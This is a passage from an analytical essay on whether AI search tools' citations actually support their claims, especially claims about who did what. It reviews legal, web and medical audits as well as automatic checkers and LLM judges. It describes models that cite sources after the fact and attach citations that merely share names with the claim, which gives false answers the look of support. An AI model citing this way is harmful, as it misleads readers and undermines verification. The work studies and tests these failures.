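The fifth premise is that a citation or a check exposes any failure of the other four. AI search engines and research tools usually supply citations, so most users already have the first of these safeguards. But suppose a system wrongly answers "Morrow sued Halden" and links the sentence to the Halden news item. The link works and leads to the right paragraph, which contains both names and the word "sued".

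### Four properties of a citation

A citation can have four separate properties:

- The source exists, and the link leads to it.
- The source is suitable for the claim.
- The source supports the sentence.
- The model relied on the source when it wrote the sentence.

The citation for "Morrow sued Halden" can have all of these except support. The news item exists, a news report is a reasonable source for who sued whom, and the model may well have taken both names from it.

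Whether a cited source exists is the easiest thing to check, because a program can follow the link. Citations still fail this check fairly often. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) audited ten models that search the web and found that 2% to 15.5% of citations led nowhere, depending on the model. Not all of these sources were invented; for example, GPT-5 cited a US government climate report whose website had gone offline in June 2025.

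A working link is little evidence that the source supports the sentence beside it. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) uses the word "misgrounded" for an answer that describes the law correctly but cites a source that doesn't support it. It suggests that this may be worse than an invented case, which a reader can detect by searching for it.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) point out that existing benchmarks for AI research agents measure whether sources support claims but not whether the cited URLs exist.

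Whether a source is suitable depends on the claim. A press release from Morrow would be a good source for what its director denies, but a poor one for whether Halden falsified its records.

The hard part of judging support, as Rashkin and colleagues defined it, is often deciding which claim a citation covers. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) studied Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The model attaches citations to phrases that are typically about four tokens long. In one of their examples, the citation covers only the word "tallest", although the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

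Citations on single names could make a role swap look especially well supported. "Morrow" and "Halden" both appear in the news item, so each name could have an accurate citation in a sentence that reverses the companies' roles.

### Support without reliance

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document supports the claim and helped cause the model to make it. A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a document that gives the same answer, which they call post-rationalisation. Readers can't detect this, because the answer and citation look the same as they would if the model had used the document.

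To test for it, they gave Command R+ real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They then added a phrase the model had cited to the end of a document where it made no sense, and asked the question again with that document included. For the question of who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, they added the actor's name, Carl Weathers, to the end of an article about President Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. Command R+ gave the right answer and cited the Nixon article alongside two others.

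They counted only the cases in which the new answer repeated the original phrase, which were 63% to 70% of the total.

| Document with the added phrase | Cases counted | Model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 936 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited before | 476 | 57% |
| Cited before for a different statement | 525 | 55% |

The abstract summarises this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. That figure comes from documents the researchers had tampered with, in the worst of three conditions, and doesn't estimate how many ordinary citations are post-rationalised.

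The experiment also doesn't show where the answers came from. The model could have taken the actor's name from a relevant passage and cited the Nixon article unnecessarily. But the results are good evidence that Command R+ often cites a document because it contains the right words, which is a serious weakness for claims about who did what.

A study of a model's internal workings points the same way. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda. Each question came once with a document that stated the answer and once with a similar sentence about something else. The instructions were to cite the document only if it was relevant. The researchers then copied internal vectors from one run into the other, much as in the experiments on binding, and measured the effect on the model's tendency to cite:

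$$\text{score}=\frac{D_{\text{edited}}-D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}}-D_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

Here $D$ is the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence. When they edit the run with the irrelevant document, a score of 1 means the edit fully restores the citation, and 0 means it has no effect.

One of the most important signals came from the repeated name. After processing "Uganda" in the document, the model in effect marked "Uganda" in the question as a repeat. The question was identical in both runs, but changing the vector for that word in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. If the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it, the vector for the answer should have been among the most decisive, but it wasn't. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that whether the model cites a document depends heavily on matching names.

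If larger models work the same way, they would be about as likely to put a citation on "Morrow sued Halden" as on "Halden sued Morrow", because the question and the news item share both names in either case. This is an extrapolation, since the study covers one small model with one document at a time. Its irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so it didn't test a document with the right names in the wrong roles.

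A more direct test would be to swap the companies in the news item and ask again. If the answer didn't change, the model couldn't have been relying on the item to tell who sued whom. Wallat and colleagues propose a condition of this kind but didn't test it. The experiments on knowledge conflict did something similar with substituted names, and most of the recent large models nearly always followed an altered sentence when it was presented alone. When a strong model has a short, clear document, the main danger is therefore probably not that it will fail to rely on the document, though it could still misread who sued even while relying on the document entirely.

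### How three audits graded answers

Experiments like these use artificial documents, while audits grade the answers that a system's ordinary users would receive. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested legal research tools. Seo and colleagues tested general models with web search, and Wong and colleagues tested medical answers from Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity.

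| | Legal tools | Models with web search | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 202 queries, three tools | 11,200 questions, ten models, 761,495 citations | 178 queries, two services |
| Graders | Legal experts | GPT-4o mini, compared with people on 200 citations | GPT-4o, with human spot checks |
| What counted as an error | A false statement, or a citation that doesn't support its claim | A claim that the cited page doesn't make | Missing context, such as a dispute over a diagnosis |
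| Result | Errors on 17% to 33% of queries | Errors in 30.6% of citations | Dispute missing from 31% to 44% of answers about symptoms |

None of the three counted role errors separately. Their published examples do show which kinds occurred.

### Legal research tools

The vendors of the legal tools gave strong assurances. An official at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said the company avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content and on built-in checks. LexisNexis advertised at least five checkpoints for every prompt.

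Magesh and colleagues registered their queries in advance, so they couldn't later pick ones that made the tools look bad, and ran them between March and May 2024. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 41%, and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI 19%. When a fourth person graded 48 of the answers again without seeing the first grades, their grades matched the original ones 85.4% of the time.

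Error rates can be misleading when a tool often fails to answer. Lexis+ AI and Practical Law both made errors on slightly more than one query in six. But 62% of Practical Law's answers were incomplete, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI. Among the remaining answers, nearly half of Practical Law's contained an error, compared with about one in five for Lexis+ AI.

The first version of the study didn't include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LawNext (2024), a site that covers legal technology, objected that the study unfairly compared Lexis+ AI with Practical Law, which wasn't the comparable Thomson Reuters product. The researchers then tested the Westlaw tool, and it made errors on a third of the queries. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, which left more chances for error.

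Magesh and colleagues describe a failure to distinguish between legal actors, such as a court and the people arguing before it, but don't give a rate. The 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* lists ten examples of Westlaw's errors. In at least four, the tool credits a court with something that a defendant or a lower court had said or decided:

| Case | Westlaw's answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
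| *Bragg v. Linden Research* | The court recognised players' rights in digital content they had made for the game Second Life. | Linden, the defendant, had announced that it would recognise them. |
| *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* | The case recognised a federal statute as unconstitutional. | The defendant argued this, and the court rejected the argument. |
| *Chizmar v. Mackie* | Alaska's Supreme Court opposed claims for emotional damage without physical injury. | A trial court had ruled this way, and the Supreme Court reversed it. |
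| *Doo v. Packwood* | The court found a restriction on the use of a building potentially unenforceable. | A trial court had found it unenforceable, and the appeal court reversed that finding. |

All four answers name a real case on the right subject, so a lawyer who checked only that the case existed and was relevant would miss the error. Two of the answers attribute to the higher court the ruling it overturned.

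The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so four in ten is not an error rate. Still, it suggests that wrong-party errors may be much more common in answers about court cases than in the summaries of novels, where few errors were misstatements. Judgments are full of other people's arguments, so a sentence from the middle of a judgment may express a view that the court goes on to reject.

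Westlaw also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the sentence first, then added citations and left out cases marked as no longer good law. If so, it left out the citations that readers most needed to check.

These results are now dated, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. Some newer evidence suggests that citation problems don't disappear as models improve. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations didn't consistently fall, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. But a general chatbot's record is weak evidence about a legal tool with its own database.

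### CiteTrace

Seo and colleagues' dataset, CiteTrace, is much larger and more recent. They took 400 questions from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, on subjects ranging from programming and medicine to cooking and law. In March and April 2026, they put every question to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They downloaded the cited pages where possible and used GPT-4o mini to compare each passage that had a citation with the page it cited.

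| Rating | Meaning | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page makes the claim. | 61.2% |
| Amplified | The answer is more certain or more general than the page. | 7.1% |
| Contradicted | The page concludes the opposite. | 1.1% |
| Misattributed | The page has related material, but from a different context. | 6.1% |
| Fabricated | The page doesn't make the claim. | 24.5% |

Only the last two ratings count towards the 30.6% failure rate. Seo and colleagues leave out contradictions because the source contains the claim in some form, so a reader could check it. This is unfortunate for role claims, because if the judge rated "Morrow sued Halden" as contradicted by the news item, the reversal wouldn't count as a failure. The judge might instead rate the claim as misattributed, or miss the reversal and rate it as supported.

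Contradictions were rare, at about one citation in 92, and most were probably not role swaps. But the questions weren't a good test of role swaps, because a question such as how much vitamin A is in fish oil will rarely get an answer about what one party did to another.

The published examples include wrong-speaker errors. One of Perplexity's models wrote that "commercial sources claim" probiotics help people resist germs in contaminated water, and cited a probiotics company's blog. That claim doesn't appear on the cited page. The audit rates this as fabricated, but the sentence also wrongly attributes a claim to the company.

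In another example, GPT-5 cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for the statement that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and added that counting only deaths was "a trivially narrow standard". The audit rates the whole sentence as fabricated, but the 99.4% follows from the CDC page's estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths. The comment about the narrow standard is GPT-5's own opinion, and the citation makes it look like the CDC's. A single rating for the whole sentence can't show that the figure is supported and only the opinion is misattributed.

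The 30.6% may therefore include some claims that a careful reader would accept. The researchers also cut off each page after 50,000 characters, so a claim supported later in a long document could look fabricated. However, the judge did well when compared with people, with a balanced accuracy of 92% on 200 citations.

Comparisons between companies need more caution. Only 12.9% of citations from Anthropic's models failed, compared with 43.8% from OpenAI's, but the researchers extracted the text they checked in different ways. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the two sentences before each citation, which may include material the citation wasn't meant to cover. For Anthropic, they used a field called "cited_text". In the one Claude example they print, this text matches the source almost word for word. If the field contains a quotation from the source instead of Claude's own sentence,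 the citation would nearly always pass.

That same example shows that a source can support a claim and still be unsuitable. The question was why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, and the supporting source was a fitness app's marketing blog. Across the audit, 27.1% of citations were to kinds of source that Seo and colleagues considered unsuitable for the subject.

Failures also add up over a response. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 12.7 citations per response, and although only 13.1% of these citations failed, 62.9% of responses contained at least one failure. If failures were independent and every response had the average number of citations, about 83% of responses would contain one, so failures seem to cluster in certain responses.

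*Autonomous Research Agents* (August 2026), a survey, finds that no benchmark audits the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to source reliability. CiteTrace comes close, but it doesn't measure whether the model relied on the cited page, and its ratings have no category for claims that name the wrong party.

### Medical answers

To test their argument that accurate statements can still mislead, Wong and colleagues searched for 13 diagnoses that are controversial in the medical literature. Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity always mentioned the controversy when the search was for the name alone, but only 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's did when the researchers asked for the symptoms.

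Answers about the complications of medical procedures had a similar gap. Google's service gave statistics on how rare the complications were for only 4% of queries, and Perplexity did so for 5%. A patient could check every listed complication against its source and still overestimate the risk.

A claim about who did what can mislead in the same way. An answer could accurately report that Ortiz accused Halden of falsifying test records and cite the news item, but leave out that she worked for Morrow. Readers would probably judge the accusation differently if they knew that.

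The services also cited very different pages depending on whether the question asked why a procedure was safe or why it was dangerous. The overlap (shared pages divided by all pages cited for either question) was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. So a user who asks "Why did Morrow sue Halden?" may get an answer that repeats the reversed roles and cites a source. This isn't inevitable, since the legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested were most accurate on questions that contained a false premise.

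The medical audit describes one wrong-party error but doesn't count how often such errors occurred. Searches about trans men sometimes brought up information about trans patients assigned male at birth, so real evidence was attached to the wrong group. An earlier medical audit, which Seo and colleagues cite, found that up to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. That figure doesn't separate out errors involving the wrong drug or the wrong patients.

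### Research agents and systems inside companies

Results for research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, vary widely between benchmarks. Rao and colleagues describe one benchmark of 100 advanced research tasks, in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In another, with 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Neither benchmark's scores measure the rate of role errors.

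A company choosing a system to search its contracts or customer records should therefore ask what a supplier's figure measures. A promise that every citation is real may mean only that the cited documents exist. A system may have a low error rate because it left many questions unanswered, and as Practical Law's results show, the error rate among the answers it did give can still be high. Results on public documents may also be a poor guide to how a system will perform on a collection of nearly identical contracts.

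The company could run a small audit. Staff would collect answers that credit someone with an act or a statement, open each cited passage, and record whether it names the same party in the same role. They would also need to include answers without citations, since some of Westlaw's worst errors had none. Counting one kind of error in a working system is feasible, as Caruzzo and colleagues did in the clinical system where 7.8% of the drug and disease pairs had misattributed evidence.

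### Whether readers check

The best defence of citations is that they don't have to be perfect, because readers can check them. Someone who doubts that Morrow sued Halden can open the linked news item and find the answer in its first three words, instead of having to search for the story. Even if only a few people check, their complaints could lead the operator to fix the error for everyone.

How much this helps depends on how often readers check and how often they notice the error. If they check a share $c$ of the citations and notice a share $d$ of the errors they could find there, the error rate falls from $e$ to

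$$e_{\text{left}}=e(1-cd)$$

As an invented example, suppose 10% of citations are wrong, readers check one in ten, and they notice 90% of the errors in those they check. Then $10\%\times(1-0.1\times0.9)=9.1\%$ of citations still mislead them. Even an easy check catches few errors if readers rarely make it.

Seo and colleagues say that users rarely check cited pages, which may be right, but their evidence is weak. They cite a 2003 study of how people judge websites, which long predates AI search, and a 2023 audit that mainly examined whether citations support the statements they accompany. They also cite research suggesting that more citations make an answer seem more credible whether or not the sources support it. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that proper user studies are still needed on how misleading citations affect trust.

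Lawyers have unusually strong reasons to check citations, since courts can fine them for false ones. Yet *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted using propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The tracker shows that professional duty and the threat of penalties don't make checking reliable. It can't be used to estimate what share of lawyers check, because those who catch an error before filing leave no record, and some of the growth in cases must come from more lawyers using AI.

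At two minutes per citation, a reader would also need about 25 minutes to check a typical Claude Sonnet response from the audit. Most people would presumably check only claims that look surprising, so they would miss a role swap that replaces an unusual agent with the expected one.

Some readers who do open the source will miss the error too. In the Second Life case, according to Westlaw's answer, the court recognised "participants' full intellectual property protection", and those exact words appear in the judgment. Someone who searched the page for the phrase would find it and might stop there. To catch the error, they would have to read back to the start of the sentence, where the subject is Linden, not the court.

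## Whether general fact-checkers notice swapped roles

If readers rarely open the sources, most of the protection in the fifth premise has to come from automatic checkers, which can compare every sentence of an answer with the documents. Common checkers look for any unsupported content, and few check roles separately. How a checker computes its score determines whether it detects that "Morrow sued Halden" reverses the news item.

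### Checks that count shared words

The simplest checks count how many of an answer's words occur in the source. "Morrow sued Halden" gets a perfect score because the item contains all three words. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) compared a check of this kind with exploratory labels and found that they agreed in only 35.8% of the clear cases. The disagreements included accurate paraphrases and answers that reused the source's words but changed the relationships it described. The audit was small, but a check that only counts words is bound to make both mistakes.

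Taking word order into account doesn't solve the problem. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. The reversed sentence, "Morrow sued Halden", shares a sequence of only one word with "Halden sued Morrow", so it scores 1/3. The correct passive, "Morrow was sued by Halden", also shares a sequence of one word but is longer, so it scores 1/4, which is lower than the false sentence's score.

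Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, tested several checks that need little computing power on HaluEval, a collection in which ChatGPT wrote plausible wrong answers. In the question-answering and dialogue parts, the wrong answers tended to overlap more with the source than the right ones did, so treating high overlap as evidence of support would have done worse than guessing. Faujdar and Kadvani therefore treated high overlap as a warning sign.

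### Entailment checkers

An entailment checker takes the source as its premise and a sentence of the answer as its hypothesis. It processes the two together and estimates how likely it is that the source entails the sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. Faujdar and Kadvani use the score

$$s=1-P(\text{entailment})$$

and flag an answer if $s$ is above a threshold that they chose on separate labelled examples. If a checker puts the probability that the item entails "Morrow sued Halden" at 10%, the score is 0.9, and the sentence will probably fail.

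These checkers can handle only a limited length of text. In the summarisation part of the test, the checker received the first 800 characters of each source, so it missed about three-quarters of a typical document. It did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.567. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Faujdar and Kadvani then split the source into chunks $d_j$ and the summary into $m$ sentences $y_i$, and calculated

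$$\text{support}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j P(\text{entailment}\mid d_j,y_i)$$

This raised the AUROC to 0.683, at about twenty times the computing cost.

Each sentence takes its score from the chunk that supports it best, and the summary's score is the average across sentences. Both steps can hide a role swap. If the documents include an older report that Morrow sued Halden over unpaid invoices, that chunk supports the reversed sentence, even if the user asked about a different suit. If nine sentences have a probability of 0.95 and the swapped one has 0.05, the average is still 0.86. Using the lowest probability instead of the average would expose the swapped sentence, but in this test it gave a lower AUROC, 0.633.

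### HANS and the reliance on shared words

An entailment model can also rely on shared words. McCoy and colleagues showed this in 2019 with HANS, which *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) describes as adversarial. Its sentence pairs are built around three shortcuts. The simplest is to assume that a premise entails any sentence made from its own words. The other two are to assume that it entails any unbroken run of its words, or any complete phrase within it.

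*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) gives an example with reversed roles. The premise is "The judge and the president advised the scientist", and the hypothesis is "The scientist advised the judge". A model that relies on word overlap wrongly predicts that the premise entails the hypothesis.

*UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT-base, a small model from 2018, was right on 84.6% of a standard entailment test after ordinary training. On the HANS pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from them, it was right only 9.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A training method meant to remove shortcuts such as relying on shared words raised this to 54%, but results varied widely between runs.

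Newer checkers start from better models, and some, including the one Faujdar and Kadvani used, are also trained on examples that people wrote to fool earlier checkers. The 9.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how newer checkers would do. But a good score on a general entailment test is weak evidence that a checker can detect reversed roles, since BERT-base also scored well.

### A checker trained on swapped subjects and objects

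Training on swaps seems to help. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) trained a checker for translations into English from Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka. They introduced errors into correct translations in five ways, one of which was to swap the subject and object of a verb, turning "The manager contacted the client" into "The client contacted the manager". The checker received both the Sinhala and English sentences and marked each English word as right or wrong.

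Swaps were the hardest errors to detect. The checker's F1 score, which combines the share of wrong words it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.804 for swaps and 0.841 overall. It was 0.916 for replaced names and 0.933 for changed numbers. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke say swaps are harder to detect because every swapped word has a counterpart in the source and only the roles differ.

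The score for swaps comes from too few examples to show that swaps are harder than the next hardest type, which scored 0.828. Only 206 of the 15,000 sentence pairs had a swap as their first or only error. About a fifth of all pairs were in the test set, so it probably contained around 40 of these, some with a second error.

The task also differs from checking an answer against an English document. A Sinhala sentence and its English translation share hardly any words, so the checker couldn't rely on word overlap, the shortcut that HANS exposes. Some errors were also recognisable from the English alone. A version of the checker trained without the Sinhala sentences still reached an AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.970 for the full version. A checker might notice that a ball kicking a boy is odd, but "Morrow sued Halden" looks ordinary even if Halden was the one who sued.

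### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the source, the question, the answer and grading instructions, and generates a verdict, usually with reasons. Some systems first split the answer into separate claims and judge each one. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) found in *Can We Trust the Judges?* that one such method tracked increasing amounts of error better than judges that graded the whole answer. Their 2025 experiments compared answers with a reference answer instead of a source document.

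The most encouraging result for role claims comes from *Evaluation-as-Search*, the search for failures in AI meeting assistants. Its judge was GPT-5.2, with instructions that covered misattribution. It scored answers from 1 to 5, and 3 or below counted as a failure. To test the judge, the researchers had GPT-5.2 plant one error in each of 239 answers that the judge had scored at least 4.

| Planted error | Answers | Caught |
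|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | 95 | 93 |
| Reversed claim | 58 | 55 |
| Changed number | 56 | 44 |
| Invented detail | 18 | 15 |
| Wrong time or order | 12 | 12 |

The judge missed far more of the changed numbers, which is good evidence that errors about who did what are not always the hardest to catch. But the conditions were favourable. A transcript labels each turn with its speaker, so the judge could compare names directly. That doesn't work for a role swap, where both names are correct. The same model planted and judged the errors, and planted errors may be more blatant than natural ones. GPT-5 was much less reliable with the natural misattributions in Ramnath and colleagues' chat summaries.

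In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) gave checkers the harder task of naming the type of error. Some entity errors replaced a party with another from the same document, and some coreference errors merged two sentences so that both acts were attributed to one subject. GPT-4o identified 76% of entity errors and 50% of coreference errors, while GPT-5 identified 57% and 42%. GPT-5 also recognised only 41% of the correct claims as correct, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. Judging by the percentages, the test had only about 21 entity errors, so the difference between the models on those could easily be chance.

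A checker can detect an error without being able to classify it. On six other benchmarks that tested only whether a claim had support, GPT-5 had the highest average of the models tested. Bai and colleagues also trained two small models, each with 8 billion parameters, to find the relevant evidence, name the error and correct it. These models identified about 90% of entity errors. Their average across all error types fell from above 90% to about 81% when a different language model had written the errors, so part of their advantage came from training on errors produced in the same way as those in the original test.

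### Checks based on attention

Other checks use the attention inside the model that writes the answer. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, describe one for medical summaries, called ClinTrace. For each token $t$ of the summary, it averages the attention to each source token $i$ over all layers and heads, giving $\bar a_t(i)$. It then adds up the attention to each source sentence $S_j$ and takes the largest total:

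$$c_t=\max_j\sum_{i\in S_j}\bar a_t(i)$$

The score for a summary sentence combines the values of $c_t$ for its tokens. A low score means the model's attention was spread thinly over the source, which Yan and colleagues treat as a sign that the sentence may contain something made up.

The method needs no second model. It worked fairly well for a model with medical training, with an AUROC of 0.77. Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of the output raised the share of faithful sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. For a general model, the AUROC was only 0.59.

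The formula doesn't depend on who did what. A model generating "Morrow sued Halden" would presumably attend mainly to the sentence about the lawsuit, so the reversed claim would get much the same score as the true one. Yan and colleagues didn't test swapped roles, but the check seems better suited to catching invented content than misread content.

### Locating the error

A warning is more useful if it identifies the wrong words. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could do this, using 1,001 answers from a science forum. In about half, they had replaced a term with a wrong one, such as "DNA" with "RNA". GPT-4o located the replaced term in 47% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 13%. Across all the models and both kinds of error, about 61% of the wrong guesses were unrelated to the actual error. The models often picked another prominent scientific term instead.

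These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they received no source document. The results therefore depend on what the models had learned about science and may be weak evidence of how well a current model can compare an answer with a passage.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HaluCheck, a test that covers newer models. One of its error types is misattribution, which transfers a fact or event from one party to another. On English texts about real subjects, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 84.9% accurate and GPT-5.4 was 71.3% accurate in deciding whether a text contained errors, with half credit for answering "uncertain". They were worse at locating the errors, with F1 scores of 73% and 43%. The main scores combine misattributions with wrong numbers and invented details, and this part of the test supplies no source.

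The other part, which is closer to grounding, uses records of software agents at work. The agent may misreport a search result or invent a reason for its next step. The evidence is in the record, so the checker needs to compare one passage with another. The best accuracy was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese, where guessing would give 50%. Even strong current models can miss errors when they have the evidence, at least in long records with many steps.

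### When the checker has the same prior knowledge

An LLM judge's prior knowledge can conflict with the source, just as the answering model's can. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, the new reference named someone who had never played football. The judge should still have accepted a candidate that matched the new reference and rejected one that didn't.

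On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. On PopQA, which consists largely of "who" questions, it fell from 98.0% to 70.9%. Lee and colleagues suggest that "who" questions still make sense after the replacement, so the conflict is less obvious. When the replacement agreed with the judge's prior knowledge, the drop almost disappeared. The judges could therefore evidently follow the procedure, and the conflict with prior knowledge caused the drop.

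Lee and colleagues conclude that this is a fundamental limitation that greater capability doesn't remove, but their own results leave room for doubt. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. On the science questions, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 lost 49.3 points, but its reasoning variant lost only 13.8.

For grounding, the worry is that the checker will approve an error because it has the same false belief as the model that made it. If both models' training favours "Morrow sued Halden", one may generate the sentence and the other may accept it, although the document has the opposite. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $e$ be the share of role claims that are wrong, and $s$ the share of those errors that agree with the checker's prior knowledge. If the checker misses a share $m_1$ of these errors and $m_0$ of the others, the remaining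 error rate is

$$e_{\text{left}}=e\,[\,s\,m_1+(1-s)\,m_0\,]$$

In an invented example, $e=2\%$, $m_1=60\%$ and $m_0=5\%$. If the checker shares none of the beliefs behind the errors, 0.1% of the claims are still wrong after checking. If it shares half of them, 0.65% are still wrong. Using a checker from another company should reduce the overlap, but probably not to zero, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

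The experiment supports this worry only indirectly. The judges' worst failure was raising false alarms by rejecting answers that matched the altered reference. Accepting answers that contradicted the reference was less of a problem. The experiment also replaced whole answers, so it did not test what happens when two parties exchange roles.

Kochelka and colleagues addressed the conflict in their grading instructions by telling the judge to treat every statement in the input as true, even nonsense, and never to lower a score for implausibility. This seems sensible for any check of faithfulness, but Lee and colleagues found that more detailed instructions and worked examples didn't solve the problem for their judges.

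### False alarms

A checker that flags too many correct sentences also causes problems, because people may start to ignore its warnings or the system may rewrite something that was right. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) measured how often this happens. GPT-5.4 answered 160 medical questions from memory. GPT-4.1 mini then compared each claim with five passages from European heart guidelines, and the system rewrote any claim it judged the passages to refute. The researchers ran every question three times with each of four search methods.

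The checker refuted claims 606 times on the first pass. Many claims were repeated, so the researchers grouped them into 160 distinct claims and reviewed them by hand. A doctor confirmed the hallucinations.

| Finding | Refutations | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Real hallucination | 284 | 59 |
| Checker's mistake | 235 | 75 |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | 18 |
| Based on another version of the guideline | 37 | 8 |
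| Total | 606 | 160 |

Only 37% of the distinct claims were real hallucinations, but these came up more often across the repeated runs, so just under half of the refutations were right.

The automatic correction step introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the checker was still flagging in the final answers. Even so, only 1.7% of the final answers contained such an error. Masimov and colleagues also estimated that 3.2% of the claims the system accepted were wrong, based on a review of 100 of them by a doctor who did not know the checker's verdicts.

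Before the doctor's review, GPT-5.4 served as a second judge of the refuted claims and a sample of accepted ones, with the same passages and instructions as the checker. It confirmed 82% of the real hallucinations, but it also agreed with 113 of the checker's 235 mistaken refutations. It disputed only 11 of 300 claims that the checker had accepted. The two models' mistakes were clearly not independent, though this could be due to the misleading passages they were both given rather than shared beliefs.

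Most of the hallucinations in this audit were wrong numbers or recommendations of the wrong strength, and the audit had no category for role swaps. Swaps are probably much rarer, so false alarms could outnumber real errors by a wider margin. Suppose 100 of 10,000 role claims are swapped. A checker that catches 98% of swaps, as the judge did with wrong speakers in meetings, would find 98. If it also flags 4.5% of correct claims, as the translation checker did with correct translations, it would raise about 446 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in five would be a real swap.

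### What can be said about role swaps

No published test seems to give a current checker an English document and an answer that only swaps the subject and object. The translation study covers this error, but in a different task. The study of meetings tests a strong judge on a different error. Together with what is known about how well models read short passages, these studies make it likely that a leading model would reject "Morrow sued Halden" if given the news item and told to check who did each act. The evidence is much weaker for small entailment checkers, which companies may prefer because they are cheap to run on every answer. It is also weaker for any checker that has to read a long court file.

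A company could test its own checker with four sentences about each event:

| Sentence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Halden sued Morrow. | Accept |
| Morrow was sued by Halden. | Accept |
| Morrow sued Halden. | Reject |
| Halden was sued by Morrow. | Reject |

A checker should pass only if it gets all four claims right, which a guesser would do one time in sixteen. A checker that relies on shared words will tend to accept all four, and one that assumes the first name is the agent will get both passive claims wrong. The set should include some well-known companies whose roles were mostly reversed in past lawsuits, and some documents that describe a second suit between the same two parties.

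## Checks that compare the roles themselves before an answer is shown

A general checker evaluates a sentence as a whole, so the details that match the source can outweigh a swapped role. A role check separates the act from the parties and compares each party's role with its role in the source. It can run after the model writes an answer and before the user sees it.

### Questions about each role

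Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, introduced a method of this kind called QASemConsistency. It draws on a style of logic in which a sentence describes an event and each party has a role in that event. "Morrow sued Halden" becomes

$$\exists e\,[\text{Suing}(e)\land\text{Agent}(e,\text{Morrow})\land\text{Patient}(e,\text{Halden})]$$

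In words, there was a lawsuit, Morrow brought it, and Halden was the defendant. People without training in linguistics find formulas like this hard to check, so QASemConsistency expresses each role as a short question and answer.

The method starts from the sentence under test. For each verb, and each noun that names an act, a parser generates questions about the roles and takes the answers from the sentence itself. A person or another model then judges whether the source supports each pair of question and answer. The swapped sentence about Halden produces two pairs:

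| Pair from "Morrow sued Halden" | Answer in the news item | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued someone? Morrow | Halden | No |
| Whom did someone sue? Halden | Morrow | No |

Both pairs fail, so the check catches the swap. The correct passive, "Morrow was sued by Halden", passes because the answer to who sued is Halden.

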